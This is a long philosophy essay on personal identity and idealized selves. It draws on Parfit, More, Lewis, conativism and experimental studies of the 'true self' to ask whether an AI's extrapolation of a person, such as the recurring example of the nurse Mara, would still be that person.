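Harry Frankfurt's work suggests that people's commitments make them who they are. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) explains his distinction between first-order desires, which arise in us, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Brown gives the examples of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, and a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents but really wants to be a painter. People are authentic in one important sense when they act on desires they wholeheartedly endorse. On this view, second-order desires make people who they really are, even when people don't act on them.

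Fred's hatred is then not part of who he really is. Yudkowsky's phrase "were more the people we wished we were" expresses much the same idea.

The distinction also matters for machines that model people. According to Brown, social media algorithms choose what users see mainly from their past behaviour. In one simplified formula, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. Brown argues that such signals are a poor guide to second-order desires. An AI that modelled Fred from his behaviour alone might likewise detect his hatred but miss his hope of losing it.

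Noggle thinks that higher-order desires usually get their content from the core, and that when the two diverge, the core makes the person who they are. Suppose a manager tells Mara that good nurses don't grieve for patients, and for a week she wishes she didn't grieve. Her wish is a desire about her own desires and feelings, but it is shallow, and her grief is a better guide to who she is. Noggle is right that a desire doesn't become central just by being about another desire. Fred's case suggests that an attitude doesn't become central just because a lot depends on it, either.

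A person's commitments may include ideals of who to become. Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are already part of a person's motivations. Mara's hope of becoming more patient is as much hers as her impatience is. If so, Noggle's two questions overlap, because what kind of self to be depends partly on what Mara already wants. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial. This is a weaker defence, because an account of what is good for people can't take for granted which changes are good for them.

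People can fall far short of their ideals. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who often apologizes when she has done nothing wrong and resolves not to be that person any more. The next time a conversation becomes tense, she still feels that she should apologize, and she does. White treats both how Samantha thinks of herself and how situations strike her as dimensions of her practical identity. Her resolution has already changed her, since she is now disappointed when she backslides. But she is still partly the person she disowns, and if she said that the apologies were not really hers, she would be avoiding responsibility for them.

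Fred can't get rid of his hatred just by disapproving of it. An extrapolation based only on his ideals would describe the person he would like to be and leave out much of his actual character.

### Whether wishing for a change makes it one's own

Fred hopes to change, but people also dread changes in themselves. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who wants to share his wealth with the peasants but expects to grow conservative with age. Altshuler describes how Schechtman and the philosopher Peter Goldie disagree about this case. Schechtman thinks the change threatens the young man's survival in a subtle sense, unless the older man keeps some empathy with him. The older man would have to recognize his old ideals as his own and give them some weight, though he wouldn't have to obey them. Goldie found this too restrictive, because growing up means leaving some aims behind completely, and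 because a man can be ashamed of his youthful self only if that self was his.

Altshuler suggests that Schechtman is looking forward from the young nobleman's position and Goldie is looking back from the old man's. Someone looking forward may take no comfort in knowing that a change will be gradual. The young nobleman might even prefer a sudden transformation, because it would spare him from slowly losing everything he believes in.

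The forward view seems more relevant to idealized selves, because the actual person has to decide whose wishes to follow. Schechtman's condition is also less strict than Noggle's rule. Suppose the thousand-year Mara no longer believes in God but understands what prayer means to the nurse and takes it into account in her advice. She would meet Schechtman's condition, although she has lost part of the nurse's core. She would fail it if she found prayer merely silly. But Goldie's point applies to Fred, who would not want a better version of himself to give his hatred any weight.

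Unlike the nobleman, Fred wants his change. But a wish to change can be vague. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate. A student might take a music class because she hopes to come to love symphonies that now bore her, though she can't say exactly what she will love about them. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a value she grasps only dimly. In Callard's view, the self the student is trying to become sets the standard for her efforts, rather than the other way round.

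Williams gave more authority to the present perspective. *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a lecture handout on his work, summarizes his view that people can criticize their present values only from that perspective. Mara may expect to have better values one day, but that expectation can motivate her now only because she is already dissatisfied with her current ones. Callard could agree that aspiration begins with dissatisfaction and still hold that the later self understands better what it was about.

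Giving authority to the later self is risky, because aspirations can go wrong. The Mara who ended up wanting to fill the world with pattern-making machines began by trying to be a better nurse. She could say that the nurse had vaguely wanted the patterns all along. Callard can reject this claim only by requiring that the new value be worth having. But then much of the later self's authority comes from the worth of what it values, and less from the actual person's wish to change.

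The wish still matters, because it can distinguish the changes a person sought from those that happened along the way. Mara set out to become wiser and more patient, so her patience after a thousand years is a change she sought. Whether the same is true of her unbelief depends on what she wanted at the start. If she wanted to find out whether God exists, whatever the answer, then her unbelief is a result of her own inquiry, and the nurse has some reason to take it seriously. If she only wanted to understand God better, the nurse could fairly say she never asked for unbelief.

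## Whether improvement preserves a self that decline would end

An idealization is supposed to change a person for the better, as Mara hoped study would make her wiser and more patient. But Parfit counts psychological links the same way whether a change is for better or worse. A nurse who grows crueller and more confused could keep as many links to her old self as one who grows kinder and wiser. Yet people often say that someone who has become a worse person "isn't himself any more" and that someone who has reformed has "found himself". If improvement preserves a person where an equally large decline would not, a far-idealized self has a better claim to be the actual person than the size of the change suggests.

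### Two futures that keep the same amount

Max More, in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), distinguishes deterioration from development. Deterioration weakens or destroys an attribute without adding anything to compensate, as when someone loses a memory or can no longer do sums in their head. Development keeps at least part of the attribute and adds to it or alters it. More's example is a synthetic visual system that does everything its owner's eyes did and also sees infrared. If the system had worse night vision than the eyes it replaced, the change would be partly a deterioration. People willingly exchange old traits for ones they value more, but few would choose to lose them without gaining anything in return.

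More holds that "the degree of connectedness is unaffected by the direction of change", and he does not conclude that development preserves identity better than decline does. In practice, development usually breaks fewer links because it keeps part of what was there, but equal losses reduce connectedness equally in either direction. He adds that someone who improved drastically and all at once might cease to exist, just as someone might after a massive stroke.

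More thinks that whether a person improves or declines affects how much reason they have to care about their future self. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self* (2014), he describes two futures several decades away in which a person keeps 40% of their present attributes. In one, they have shed traits they find ignoble and gained abilities they wanted. In the other, their good nature has faded and they have developed qualities that would make them shudder today. He thinks people would sacrifice far more now for the improved self than for the corrupted one, though they are equally connected to both.

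In reply to the philosopher Raymond Martin, More makes a stronger claim about ideal selves. Martin imagined a painless operation that would instantly make someone more patient, generous and intelligent, but would erase more of their memories the more it improved them. He thought most people would choose to become the person they most want to be, even if they ceased to be the person they are. More agrees that many would have the operation, but he thinks most of them would survive it. He argues that memories make up a small part of a person's connectedness and values a large part, and that nobody would give up their values to become their ideal self, since someone who values honesty, for example, doesn't picture their ideal self as a liar.

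More's argument is plausible for an ideal self that a person pictures now. Mara the nurse would picture herself as a wiser and more patient believer. But the idealized selves that Railton and Yudkowsky describe may be people the actual person would never have pictured. The Mara who has thought for a thousand years has lost her faith, so More's argument does not show that the nurse would survive as this later Mara.

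### Brain damage and pills

Psychologists have asked ordinary people which changes a person can survive. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either the memories of his own life or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Participants therefore gave conscience more weight than memory, which Locke had made central to personal identity. But 4 was the neutral point, so on average they only leaned towards denying that the man without a conscience was Jim.

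In a second experiment, 209 Americans considered pills that would each permanently remove one of 62 traits. They rated the effect from 0% ("They're the same person as before") to 100% ("They're completely different now"). Removing a moral trait scored 61% on average, against 52% for personality traits, 40% for desires, 39% for memories and 38% for perception. Losing religious piety, which is what happened to Mara, scored 52%, the lowest of the twelve moral traits, though participants disagreed widely about it (the standard deviation was 33 points).

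Some of these pills would improve the person who took them. Removing psychopathy scored 74%, more than the 64% for removing empathy. By this measure, participants thought a moral improvement could change someone as much as a moral loss.

FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the main finding in 2025. Their study also compared morality with ideology and religion. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes further evidence from real illnesses, a 2015 study in which Strohminger and Nichols questioned patients' families. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral character, were more inclined to see the patient as a different person than were relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease or a disease that affects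 movement.

### Phineas Gage for better and for worse

In a 2015 experiment, the philosopher Kevin Tobia compared improvement with decline by adapting the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. Gage had been mild and responsible, but after the accident he became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Some participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and others read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. Those who read that he became cruel were more inclined to think the accident had left a different person.

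Tobia's 2016 article "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics" discusses what this means for medicine. According to the summary in Brains Blog's neuroethics symposium on the article, his data seem to show that even a very large change can appear to preserve identity if it improves the person, while a smaller change for the worse can appear to threaten it.

In the comments, Vilius Dranseika doubted that the two Gage stories describe equally large changes. If people expect human beings to improve morally, a decline may seem larger because it goes against that expectation. Dranseika compared this to a moving body, which takes more force to turn around than to speed up. Participants might then be responding to the apparent size of the change after all. In a small pilot that Dranseika ran, people rated the size of Gage's change, but the ratings for both stories were too high to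 reveal a difference.

Improvement may seem less disruptive to identity than decline partly because people expect to improve. In *Personal Change and the Continuity of the Self* (2017), Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels asked people about possible changes in themselves. Participants generally thought that improving would disrupt their identity less than getting worse. But a decline seemed highly disruptive when they expected to improve, and less so when they expected to get worse.

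Tobia suspects that changes seem to preserve identity when they take a person towards what human beings are meant to become. A two-year-old who speaks in one-word sentences may grow into an eloquent adult, and nobody doubts that this is the same person. People would be less sure if an eloquent adult gradually came to speak like a two-year-old. But Tobia thinks that some great improvements would end a person's existence, and he cites Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming someone else, such as a god.

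If Tobia is right, his experiments mainly support modest idealizations. A Mara with ten more years of reading has developed as people often do. But no normal human life includes a thousand years of thought or leads to concepts that no human can hold. The Gage stories give no reason to expect that people would still see a Mara changed in either of these ways as the same person, however much she had improved.

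### A self that is good deep down

Many people seem to believe that everyone has a "true self" and that this self is good. That would help explain Tobia's result, because an improvement would look like the true self emerging, while a decline would look like something covering it up.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this idea in 2014. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of their studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed, such as someone who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. They rated how true the changed person was to the deepest and most essential aspects of their being. On a nine-point scale, ratings averaged 6.8 after changes for the better, 5.2 after changes for the worse and 5.7 after neutral changes, such as a new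 preference between cats and dogs. The type of change accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with 33% in the original study, which had 130 participants.

The pattern did not hold for every story. When a boss changed for the better, 180 participants attributed the change to the boss's true self and 224 to the "surface self", meaning things learned from society or other people. When a boss changed for the worse, 233 chose the true self and 152 the surface self. Perhaps participants suspected that the reformed boss had merely learned how to make a good impression.

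De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether only optimists think this way in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*. They had 280 Americans each read about six improvements or six declines and fill in a questionnaire about their faith in people. Misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed person would relapse, but just as likely as others to attribute the reform to the person's true self. The 39 most misanthropic people who rated true selves gave improvements an average of 5.9 and declines 4.1 on a nine-point scale.

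Another 280 Americans judged a professional assassin or a robber. People tend to see more weakness of will in an assassin who decides to quit but then kills for the money than in one who decides to carry on but is stopped by his conscience. This is apparently because they take the conscience to be his true self. Misanthropy did not change this pattern either.

De Freitas and colleagues also compared 551 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. In all four countries, participants were more likely to say someone was being true to themselves after a good change than after a bad or neutral one. The type of change accounted for 32% to 49% of the remaining variation. The samples outside the United States came from public universities, so they may not represent their countries well.

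A widespread belief in a good true self is not evidence that people have one. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, call the true self "a hopeful phantasm". They point out that people will call even a thoroughly miserable and dishonest person good deep down, so it is hard to see what could count against the belief. People also think that nations, rock bands and scientific papers keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. This suggests that the belief reflects a general habit of thought rather than an insight into persons.

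### The same person, or just alike

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that such experiments may not be about numerical identity. Participants who say that Jim is "not the same person" without his conscience may mean only that he is very unlike his old self. Presumably few of them would conclude that Jim's wife was now a widow. The pill experiment is especially open to this objection, because "completely different now" naturally describes a great loss of similarity, and a percentage is an odd answer to whether there is one individual or two.

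Strohminger and Nichols note that some philosophers, including Parfit, have treated identity as a matter of degree, and that people seem willing to say that someone has partly survived. But people would also answer in degrees if they were thinking about similarity, so their answers do not settle whether they meant identity.

*Not the Same Same*, by Melissa Finlay and Christina Starmans (2022), supports the objection. They asked participants about similarity and numerical identity separately. A moral change made someone seem much less like their former self, but did little to convince participants that a different individual had taken their place.

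Another group of experimenters tried to separate identity from similarity by asking about moral duties. Participants read about patients who had switched bodies, judged who was who, and then decided which patient should die or, in a second study, spend the rest of their life alone in a care home. We usually owe duties to a particular individual, not to whoever is most like them, so these choices might reveal whom participants took each patient to be. Continuity of moral character mattered here too, and the experimenters concluded that people were tracking something like personal identity. But loyalty may also depend on character. A man might feel that he owed less to a friend who had become cruel, without doubting that the friend was the same person.

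*Identity Is Essentially Moral* (Strohminger, 2018) describes the perception of identity as "primarily a process for tracking moral agents, rather than differentiating individuals". If so, the judgments in these experiments are about whether someone is still the sort of person others knew and could rely on. They are good evidence about which traits people treat as central to practical identity, but they provide little evidence about whether the thousand-year Mara is numerically the same person as the nurse.

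Even if participants did mean numerical identity, they might be wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest that everyday beliefs about identity may be the data a theory has to explain, and they doubt that philosophers' intuitions deserve much more weight than anyone else's. But common beliefs can still be biased. Brains Blog gives the example of governments that chemically castrate sex offenders. People who see this as an improvement may not notice how much of an offender's character it removes. People who admire an idealized self may likewise underestimate how much of the actual person it has lost.

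### Whose improvement

Observers also disagree about which changes are improvements. In their second study, Lee and Feldman described four changes towards conservative values, including one from atheist to religious, and four towards liberal values, including one from sexist to egalitarian. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how far each change had come from the emergence of the person's true self. The averages were:

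| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Each group saw more of the true self in the changes it was likely to approve of. The effect was much larger than in the original study. The conservatives' fairly high rating for the liberal changes is unsurprising, since one of them was a change from greedy to generous, which most conservatives would welcome too.

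Mara changed from religious to atheist. A friend from church would probably say she had lost herself, while a secular friend might say she had finally become herself. They could still disagree even if both knew every fact about her thousand years of thought.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the experiments to defend idealized selves. They would argue that idealization improves people, that people survive improvement, and that the idealized Mara is therefore still Mara. But to apply this argument to the thousand-year Mara, we would first have to know that losing her faith was an improvement. Her idealized self was supposed to advise her on, among other things, whether she would be better off without her faith. If Yudkowsky's programmers used their own sense of improvement to decide which changes Fred could survive, their values would determine which Fred the AI consulted.

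A natural reply is that only the actual person's standard of improvement should count. The two friends could then stop arguing about religion and ask what the nurse herself would regard as an improvement. This is More's approach when he defines an ideal self as one the person approves of.

He also explains how such a standard can be more than a person's strongest desire. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, he borrows a thought experiment from Stephen White about a pill that lets people add, remove, strengthen or weaken their desires. A drinker's craving may be his strongest desire, but he would use the pill to remove it because it conflicts with his wishes to stay healthy, keep his job and get on with the people he loves. The drinker's values are his firmest commitments and the desires he would keep because many of his other desires support them.

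The experiments give this reply little support, because the participants did not judge people by those people's own standards. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier study about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Conservatives tended to attribute the belief to his true self. Liberals tended to attribute the desire to it, even though acting on that desire would be a decline by his own standard. The reply is therefore a proposal about how we ought to judge, and it needs some other justification, most obviously respect for the actual person's values.

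A person's standard can also change as they improve. If we keep to the nurse's original standard, she can never discover that it was mistaken. But if we update the standard at every step, it would allow even the changes that led one Mara to the pattern-making machines.

More's account does not avoid this difficulty. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4*, More writes, "Your 'values' are not your values if you would do away with them". If this applies to anything that a thousand years of thought would remove, then the faith the nurse prays in every day was never one of her values. Reflection could then never remove anyone's values, and More's claim that people keep their values in becoming their ideal selves would be true by definition. If it applies only to what she would remove today, knowing her own desires, she would probably keep her faith, and the thousand-year Mara would not be her ideal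 self.

More himself doesn't think any commitment should be completely unshakable. Someone might vow never to lie to their friends, then relax the vow on realizing how often the truth would hurt them. A standard of improvement can likewise include a willingness to revise it. More describes people who value self-transformation for its own sake. They may not know what they will become, but they want to keep correcting their faults and looking for better ways to live. He thinks it matters that they start such changes themselves, or at least make them part of who they are, rather than have change forced on them.

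So what Mara wanted from her studies matters again. If two nurses just like her lost their faith by the same steps, but one had wanted above all to keep growing and the other to stay faithful to God, the first would have more reason to accept the result. Yet both could be almost equally connected to their later selves, and their histories would be equally continuous. If the first nurse should listen to her later self more than the second should, it can't be because only the first survived.

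## Several idealized selves, and whether identity is what matters

Where Mara's studies lead her can depend on the order in which she learns things, as well as on what she wants from them. Suppose she wants to know whether God exists and reads every serious book on the question. If she starts with historians who show how people wrote and revised the scriptures, she may later read the mystics as evidence about the human mind. If she starts with the mystics and spends ten years praying as they did, she may later think the historians are describing how fallible people recorded a real revelation. Both Maras have read the same books, but one has lost her faith and the other believes more firmly than ever.

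A process is path-dependent if the order of its steps affects the result. Some path dependence comes from bad reasoning. The rules of probability give the same answer whichever of two pieces of evidence comes first, so a perfect reasoner who started with the nurse's beliefs would reach the same view of God by either route. A defender of idealized selves could therefore say that the two Maras need more idealizing. But besides evidence, ten years of prayer give Mara habits and loves that affect what she later finds worth having. Someone who moves to the coast at twenty may come to love sailing, and someone who moves to the mountains may come to love climbing, without either making a mistake about the facts.

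Such differences soon multiply. If Mara's studies contain just ten points at which she could go either way, there are 1,024 routes through them.

Assume that the believing Mara and the unbelieving Mara both changed gradually and kept equally many links to the nurse, so that they are equally continuous with her. Like the Maras who read in a convent and in a teaching hospital, they disagree about the treatment. The believer recommends the gentle one so that Mara can pray, and the unbeliever recommends the harsh one so that she can have more years of nursing. As long as these are only two ways her life might go, each could be Mara. But if both exist at once, perhaps because a machine simulates both in full detail, they can't both be Mara, because they are two people.

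### Parfit's argument from fission

Parfit's 1971 paper *Personal Identity* examines fission, in which one person is continuous with two later people at once. With Mara as the patient, his argument runs as follows:

1. Surgeons move Mara's brain into a body that has none. The woman who wakes up has Mara's character and apparent memories, and most people would agree that she is Mara.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So Mara would also survive if the surgeons moved one half successfully and destroyed the other.
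3. The surgeons now move both halves, each into its own body. Two women wake up, exactly alike, and each has Mara's character and apparent memories.
4. It is hard to believe that Mara has not survived, since either half would have been enough. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
5. It is also hard to believe that she has survived as only one of the women, since nothing could make her that one rather than the other.
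6. She can't be both women, because they are two people and she is one.
7. Mara's relation to each woman is the same as it would have been if the other half of her brain had perished, and in that case she would have survived. So this relation contains everything that matters in survival, even though it is not identity.

Parfit takes the possibility in step 6 seriously. He imagines a student who can disconnect the two halves of his brain during a maths exam, work on two calculations at once, then reunite his mind and remember both. If this makes sense, it isn't absurd to say that Mara is one person with two bodies and a divided mind. But the student has one body and soon reunites his mind, whereas the two women could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognize each other if they met. It would then be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

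Someone who resists step 7 might think the operation is as bad as death. Parfit compares this to thinking that a drug that would double one's years of life would be fatal. After fission, the extra years are lived at the same time. People can perhaps lose their identity by multiplying as well as by dying, but to treat these alike is to "confuse nought with two".

A defender of the biological view would reject step 1, because on that view Mara is the organism from which the surgeons took the brain. Parfit concedes that people who reject this step would need a different example. Switching to another theory of what matters may not avoid the difficulty, though. *All the World's a Stage* points out that a similar problem would arise for bodily continuity, or anything else that matters in survival, if it could branch.

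The two women will say that they remember Mara's childhood, which seems to imply that they were there. Parfit avoids this implication by using Sydney Shoemaker's idea of a quasi-memory. A quasi-memory feels like a memory and depends on a past experience in the same way, but the experience may have been someone else's. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. An idealized self could therefore know from the inside what the nurse's night shifts were like without having been the nurse.

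### Facts that matter in themselves

*The Unimportance of Identity* gives a second argument, which does not depend on fission. If a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological continuity, only those facts can matter in themselves. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his twin's healthy body. If a person is a body, the man who woke up would be the twin. But this would only mean that Parfit's brain had a different body below the neck. Because a new body is no more important in itself than a new heart or new kidneys, Parfit would accept the operation regardless of who the patient would be afterwards.

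Mark Johnston replies that the lesser facts can matter because of what they jointly make true. A beating heart may be unimportant in itself and still matter because it keeps someone alive. He adds that if everything consists in the movements of particles, which don't matter in themselves, Parfit's reasoning would show that nothing matters. Parfit answers that his argument relies on a closer connection than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knew all the facts about the head graft and understood the word "person" would have nothing left to discover about the patient, whereas someone who knew only how the particles moved would have a great deal to discover. This answers the objection about particles, but it doesn't quite refute Johnston, since people who care about being alive may care about the whole more than about any of its parts.

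If Parfit is right, Mara should ask which memories, values and concerns the thousand-year Mara shares with her, and how that Mara formed her views. Once she knew this, learning whether the later woman counted as "Mara" would tell her nothing more.

But his case is strongest when the successor closely resembles the original. Each woman who wakes after the operation is as close to Mara as Mara would be to herself a day later. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit also imagines beings who reproduce by dividing repeatedly. The first is continuous with all sixteen members of the fourth generation, but may be as distant from them psychologically as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson. A far-idealized self is more like these remote descendants than like the women who wake after the operation. The fission argument shows that nothing important is lost merely because such a self isn't Mara, but it leaves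 open whether everything important survives a thousand years of change.

### A copy beside the living person

In Parfit's best-known example, a scanner on Earth records the exact state of a traveller's cells while destroying their body, and a machine on Mars builds a perfect copy. Some people think the traveller has gone to Mars, and others think the traveller has died. Parfit then changes the story so that the scanner does no damage and the copy wakes up while the traveller is still on Earth. Most people would agree that this copy is not the traveller.

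Parfit calls this the Branch Line Case. In *Reasons and Persons*, the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, so the traveller has only a few days to live, while his copy on Mars will carry on with his work and family. According to Moore and Gottlieb, Parfit concludes that the copy is someone else, but that the traveller has just as much reason for special concern about the copy's future as he would have about his own.

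If an AI simulated an idealized Mara in enough detail to give the simulation a mind, Mara would be in a similar position. While the simulated Mara did her thousand years of thinking, the nurse would be waiting in the clinic to choose a treatment. Both would be psychologically continuous with the Mara whom the AI scanned. Under Parfit's psychological criterion, a later person is Mara only if no one else is also continuous with her in this way, so the simulated Mara would not be Mara. Read strictly, the criterion implies that the nurse is not Mara either. It is hard to believe that a harmless scan could end someone's existence, so a defender of the criterion would have to favour the successor who still has the original brain.

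In general, two people who exist side by side are not one person, however alike they are. So if an idealized adviser is a real being who advises the actual person, the adviser is someone else. This is true even of a simulated Mara who differs from the nurse only in knowing which treatment works. In such cases, the premise that the idealized self is not the same person is correct because the two coexist, regardless of how far the idealization went.

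It is hard to see why this sort of difference should matter to the nurse. If the scanner had destroyed Mara, the simulated mind would have had a better claim to be her, but it would have had the same thoughts and memories and understood her no better.

But the simulated Mara also differs from Parfit's copy. The dying traveller needs someone to continue his life, while the nurse plans to live her own life and only wants advice. A reason to care about someone may not be a reason to obey them. The traveller and his copy are also almost exactly alike, but a fast-thinking simulated Mara could lose nearly all her links to the nurse before the clinic closed that day. The woman in the clinic would then be by far the closer successor of the person who agreed to the scan, which is a reason to ask her if the two disagree about what that person wanted.

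Moore and Gottlieb also consider an objection they draw from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks minds depend on a particular kind of biological matter. If he is right, machines may be unable to replicate Mara's mind, and the simulation would only predict what she would say.

### Two people from the beginning

David Lewis wanted to agree with Parfit that continuity is what matters while keeping the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. His theory of persons, which gave Methuselah's body several overlapping people, also lets two people share their stages before a fission, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If Mara is going to divide, two women have been living her life all along. Each is identical with one of the women who wake up after the operation, so neither loses her identity.

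Parfit objected that one of the women might die soon after the operation while the other lived for many years. Lewis had to say that the first woman got what matters in survival, because the stage she shared with the second is connected to the second's long life, even though the first woman does not live that life herself.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the operation the two women do all their thinking with one mind. Neither can have the thought "Let me survive" just on her own behalf, because the other is having the very same thought. The wish they share must be about both of them, and it could take two forms:

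- *The weak wish.* Let at least one of us survive.
- *The strong wish.* Let all of us survive.

Lewis thinks the weak wish is the one that counts. If it were the strong one, even the woman who lives for many years would have failed to get what she wanted, which is hard to believe. He mentions a novel by Justin Leiber in which a company sells survival insurance. The company regularly records a customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. The person who has the accident still dies, so customers who are happy with this arrangement care mainly about the weak wish.

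This answers Parfit's objection but also concedes a good deal to him, because a woman who is content as long as at least one of them survives does not insist that the survivor be herself.

The reply is even less useful when Mara wants guidance. Suppose she will divide, and one successor will become the believing Mara and the other the unbelieving one. On Lewis's view, when Mara says "I want to do what I would think best after long study", two women are saying it. Either treatment will satisfy them if they want the advice of at least one of their later selves to prevail, and nothing will if they want the advice of both to prevail. Neither wish gives Mara a reason to choose one treatment over the other.

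### Whether two successors are one too many

Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, accepts that identity is not what matters, but argues that at most one successor can preserve what does matter. Savage first collects reasons other philosophers have given for wanting a single successor. Raymond Martin thinks people can hardly imagine themselves in two futures at once. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that planning presupposes one future self to carry out the plans. For Schechtman, a life story needs a single protagonist, and Susan Wolf asks how two successors would divide one person's property and obligations.

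These are good reasons to prefer an undivided life, but most of them have little to do with advice, because the nurse does not expect to live as either idealized self. Wolf's question is the most relevant, because the two idealized Maras can't both have the final say about the same patient's treatment, just as they couldn't both be the sole owner of her house.

Savage's argument begins with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experiences a person wants. Someone could enter the machine without losing any psychological link to their earlier self, yet many people feel that entering it would be much like dying. Savage concludes that survival also requires a person to continue their "life trajectory", the path of their mind through a shared world. This trajectory depends on permanent facts about the person, such as being their father's second-born child or the sole author of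 a certain paper.

A successor who is not identical with the original can't have written the original's paper. Savage therefore asks only whether the successor could have taken the original's place. Roughly, this means asking whether the successor could have written the paper and had all the original's other permanent properties if the original had never existed. A single successor can pass this test, but two successors who exist together can't, because two people can't both be the sole author of one paper. If they shared the credit, they would be co-authors, whereas the original was the sole author.

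Being one of two authors is a trivial loss compared with dying. Savage replies that people don't have to care about authorship for its own sake, because its importance follows from the theory that explains their horror of the machine. But what seems horrible about the machine is the loss of contact with the world, and both successors keep that contact after fission. A theory that required only this contact would explain the horror just as well and would allow two successors. Savage admits that it is unclear what to say if the whole world divided along with the person, giving each successor her own world.

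The idea of a life trajectory may still count against some simulated selves. A Mara who spent a thousand years thinking alone in a machine would be in much the same position as Nozick's customer, whether or not she had a rival. Savage allows that a virtual world is real enough if its inhabitants share it and can affect it in predictable ways. Simulated people who grew up together, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, might therefore continue their trajectories, while a solitary one would not.

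### Survival that depends on attitudes

Conativists hold that whether Mara survives depends partly on what she thinks about it, which the views considered so far deny. They take their name from "conation", a philosopher's word for desires and similar attitudes. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate the view with two women considering the machine that destroys travellers and copies them elsewhere. Martha looks forward to what the copy will experience and thinks she will survive. Phyllida cares about the continuity of her body and thinks the machine will kill her. They agree about everything the machine does, and neither believes in souls. Conativists conclude that both are right about themselves, because there is no further fact that either could have missed.

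Conativists disagree about whose attitudes determine whether someone is the same person. Some versions give weight to public practices, such as whom the law holds responsible for a crime and whom families keep visiting in hospital. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller mainly defend a private version. In this version, whether a future person will be you depends on whether you are connected to them by a relation you care about in the right way, which you show by anticipating their experiences as your own. Whether you were a past person depends on whether you regard them as your origin. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also think that being the same person comes in degrees, because caring does.

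On this view, when attitudes change over time, the same-person relation can hold in one direction and not in the other. Suppose the nurse regards her faith as so central that she can't anticipate the life of a woman who has lost it. By her standard, the unbelieving Mara is someone else. The unbelieving Mara cares only about an unbroken chain of memories and reasons, so by her standard the nurse is her younger self. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that both can be right.

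It then matters whose standard we use. The nurse's own attitudes seem the natural place to start, because she is the one deciding whose advice to follow. The idealized self knows more, but if her attitudes settled the matter, any successor could make herself the nurse's true self just by thinking of the nurse as her past, including the Mara who ended up loving only patterns. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow that someone may choose to defer, letting each successor's attitudes determine who comes next. A nurse who trusted her future selves in this way could count a very distant Mara as herself, though her own trust would still be what made this true.

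The nurse's attitudes might also determine which of her two successors she is. Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, defends a related theory, on which the word "I" refers to whichever candidate best fits a person's beliefs about themselves. His example is a medical student who divides. One successor qualifies as a doctor, and the other drops out and becomes an unsuccessful artist. If the student seriously planned to be a doctor, the student is the successor who qualifies. Similarly, a nurse with a settled and well-founded belief that she will always pray would be the believing Mara.

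But this makes it too easy for the nurse to dismiss bad news. If she would not count any unbeliever as herself, no idealized self of hers could tell her she was wrong about God. Conativists can point out that people don't choose what they care about, so the nurse can't disown a successor just because she dislikes the advice. But her sincere attachment to her faith would still disqualify any successor who had lost it.

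Braddon-Mitchell and Miller limit which attitudes count. Someone might look forward to being a dustbin, but nobody who was fully rational and knew the facts about dustbins could, because there is nothing it is like to be one. So a person can't survive as a dustbin. They consider going further and letting a person's survival depend on the attitudes that person would have after ideal reflection.

This further step would be circular here. To find out whether an idealized self is Mara, we would have to ask what Mara would care about once idealized, and that might depend on the order in which she learned things. The believing Mara, but not the unbelieving one, might require a successor to keep her faith. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller expect some such disagreement, because they think people's most basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. Their milder limit avoids the circle, but it excludes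 only things like dustbins, and both idealized Maras pass it easily.

### Advisers who disagree

If Parfit is right, being a different person from the nurse does not by itself make the unbelieving Mara a stranger. She has quasi-memories of the nurse's life, and she changed her mind by steps that began with the nurse's own questions. A learned outsider has neither connection. But the believing Mara has both to the same degree, so the nurse can't use them to decide which treatment to choose.

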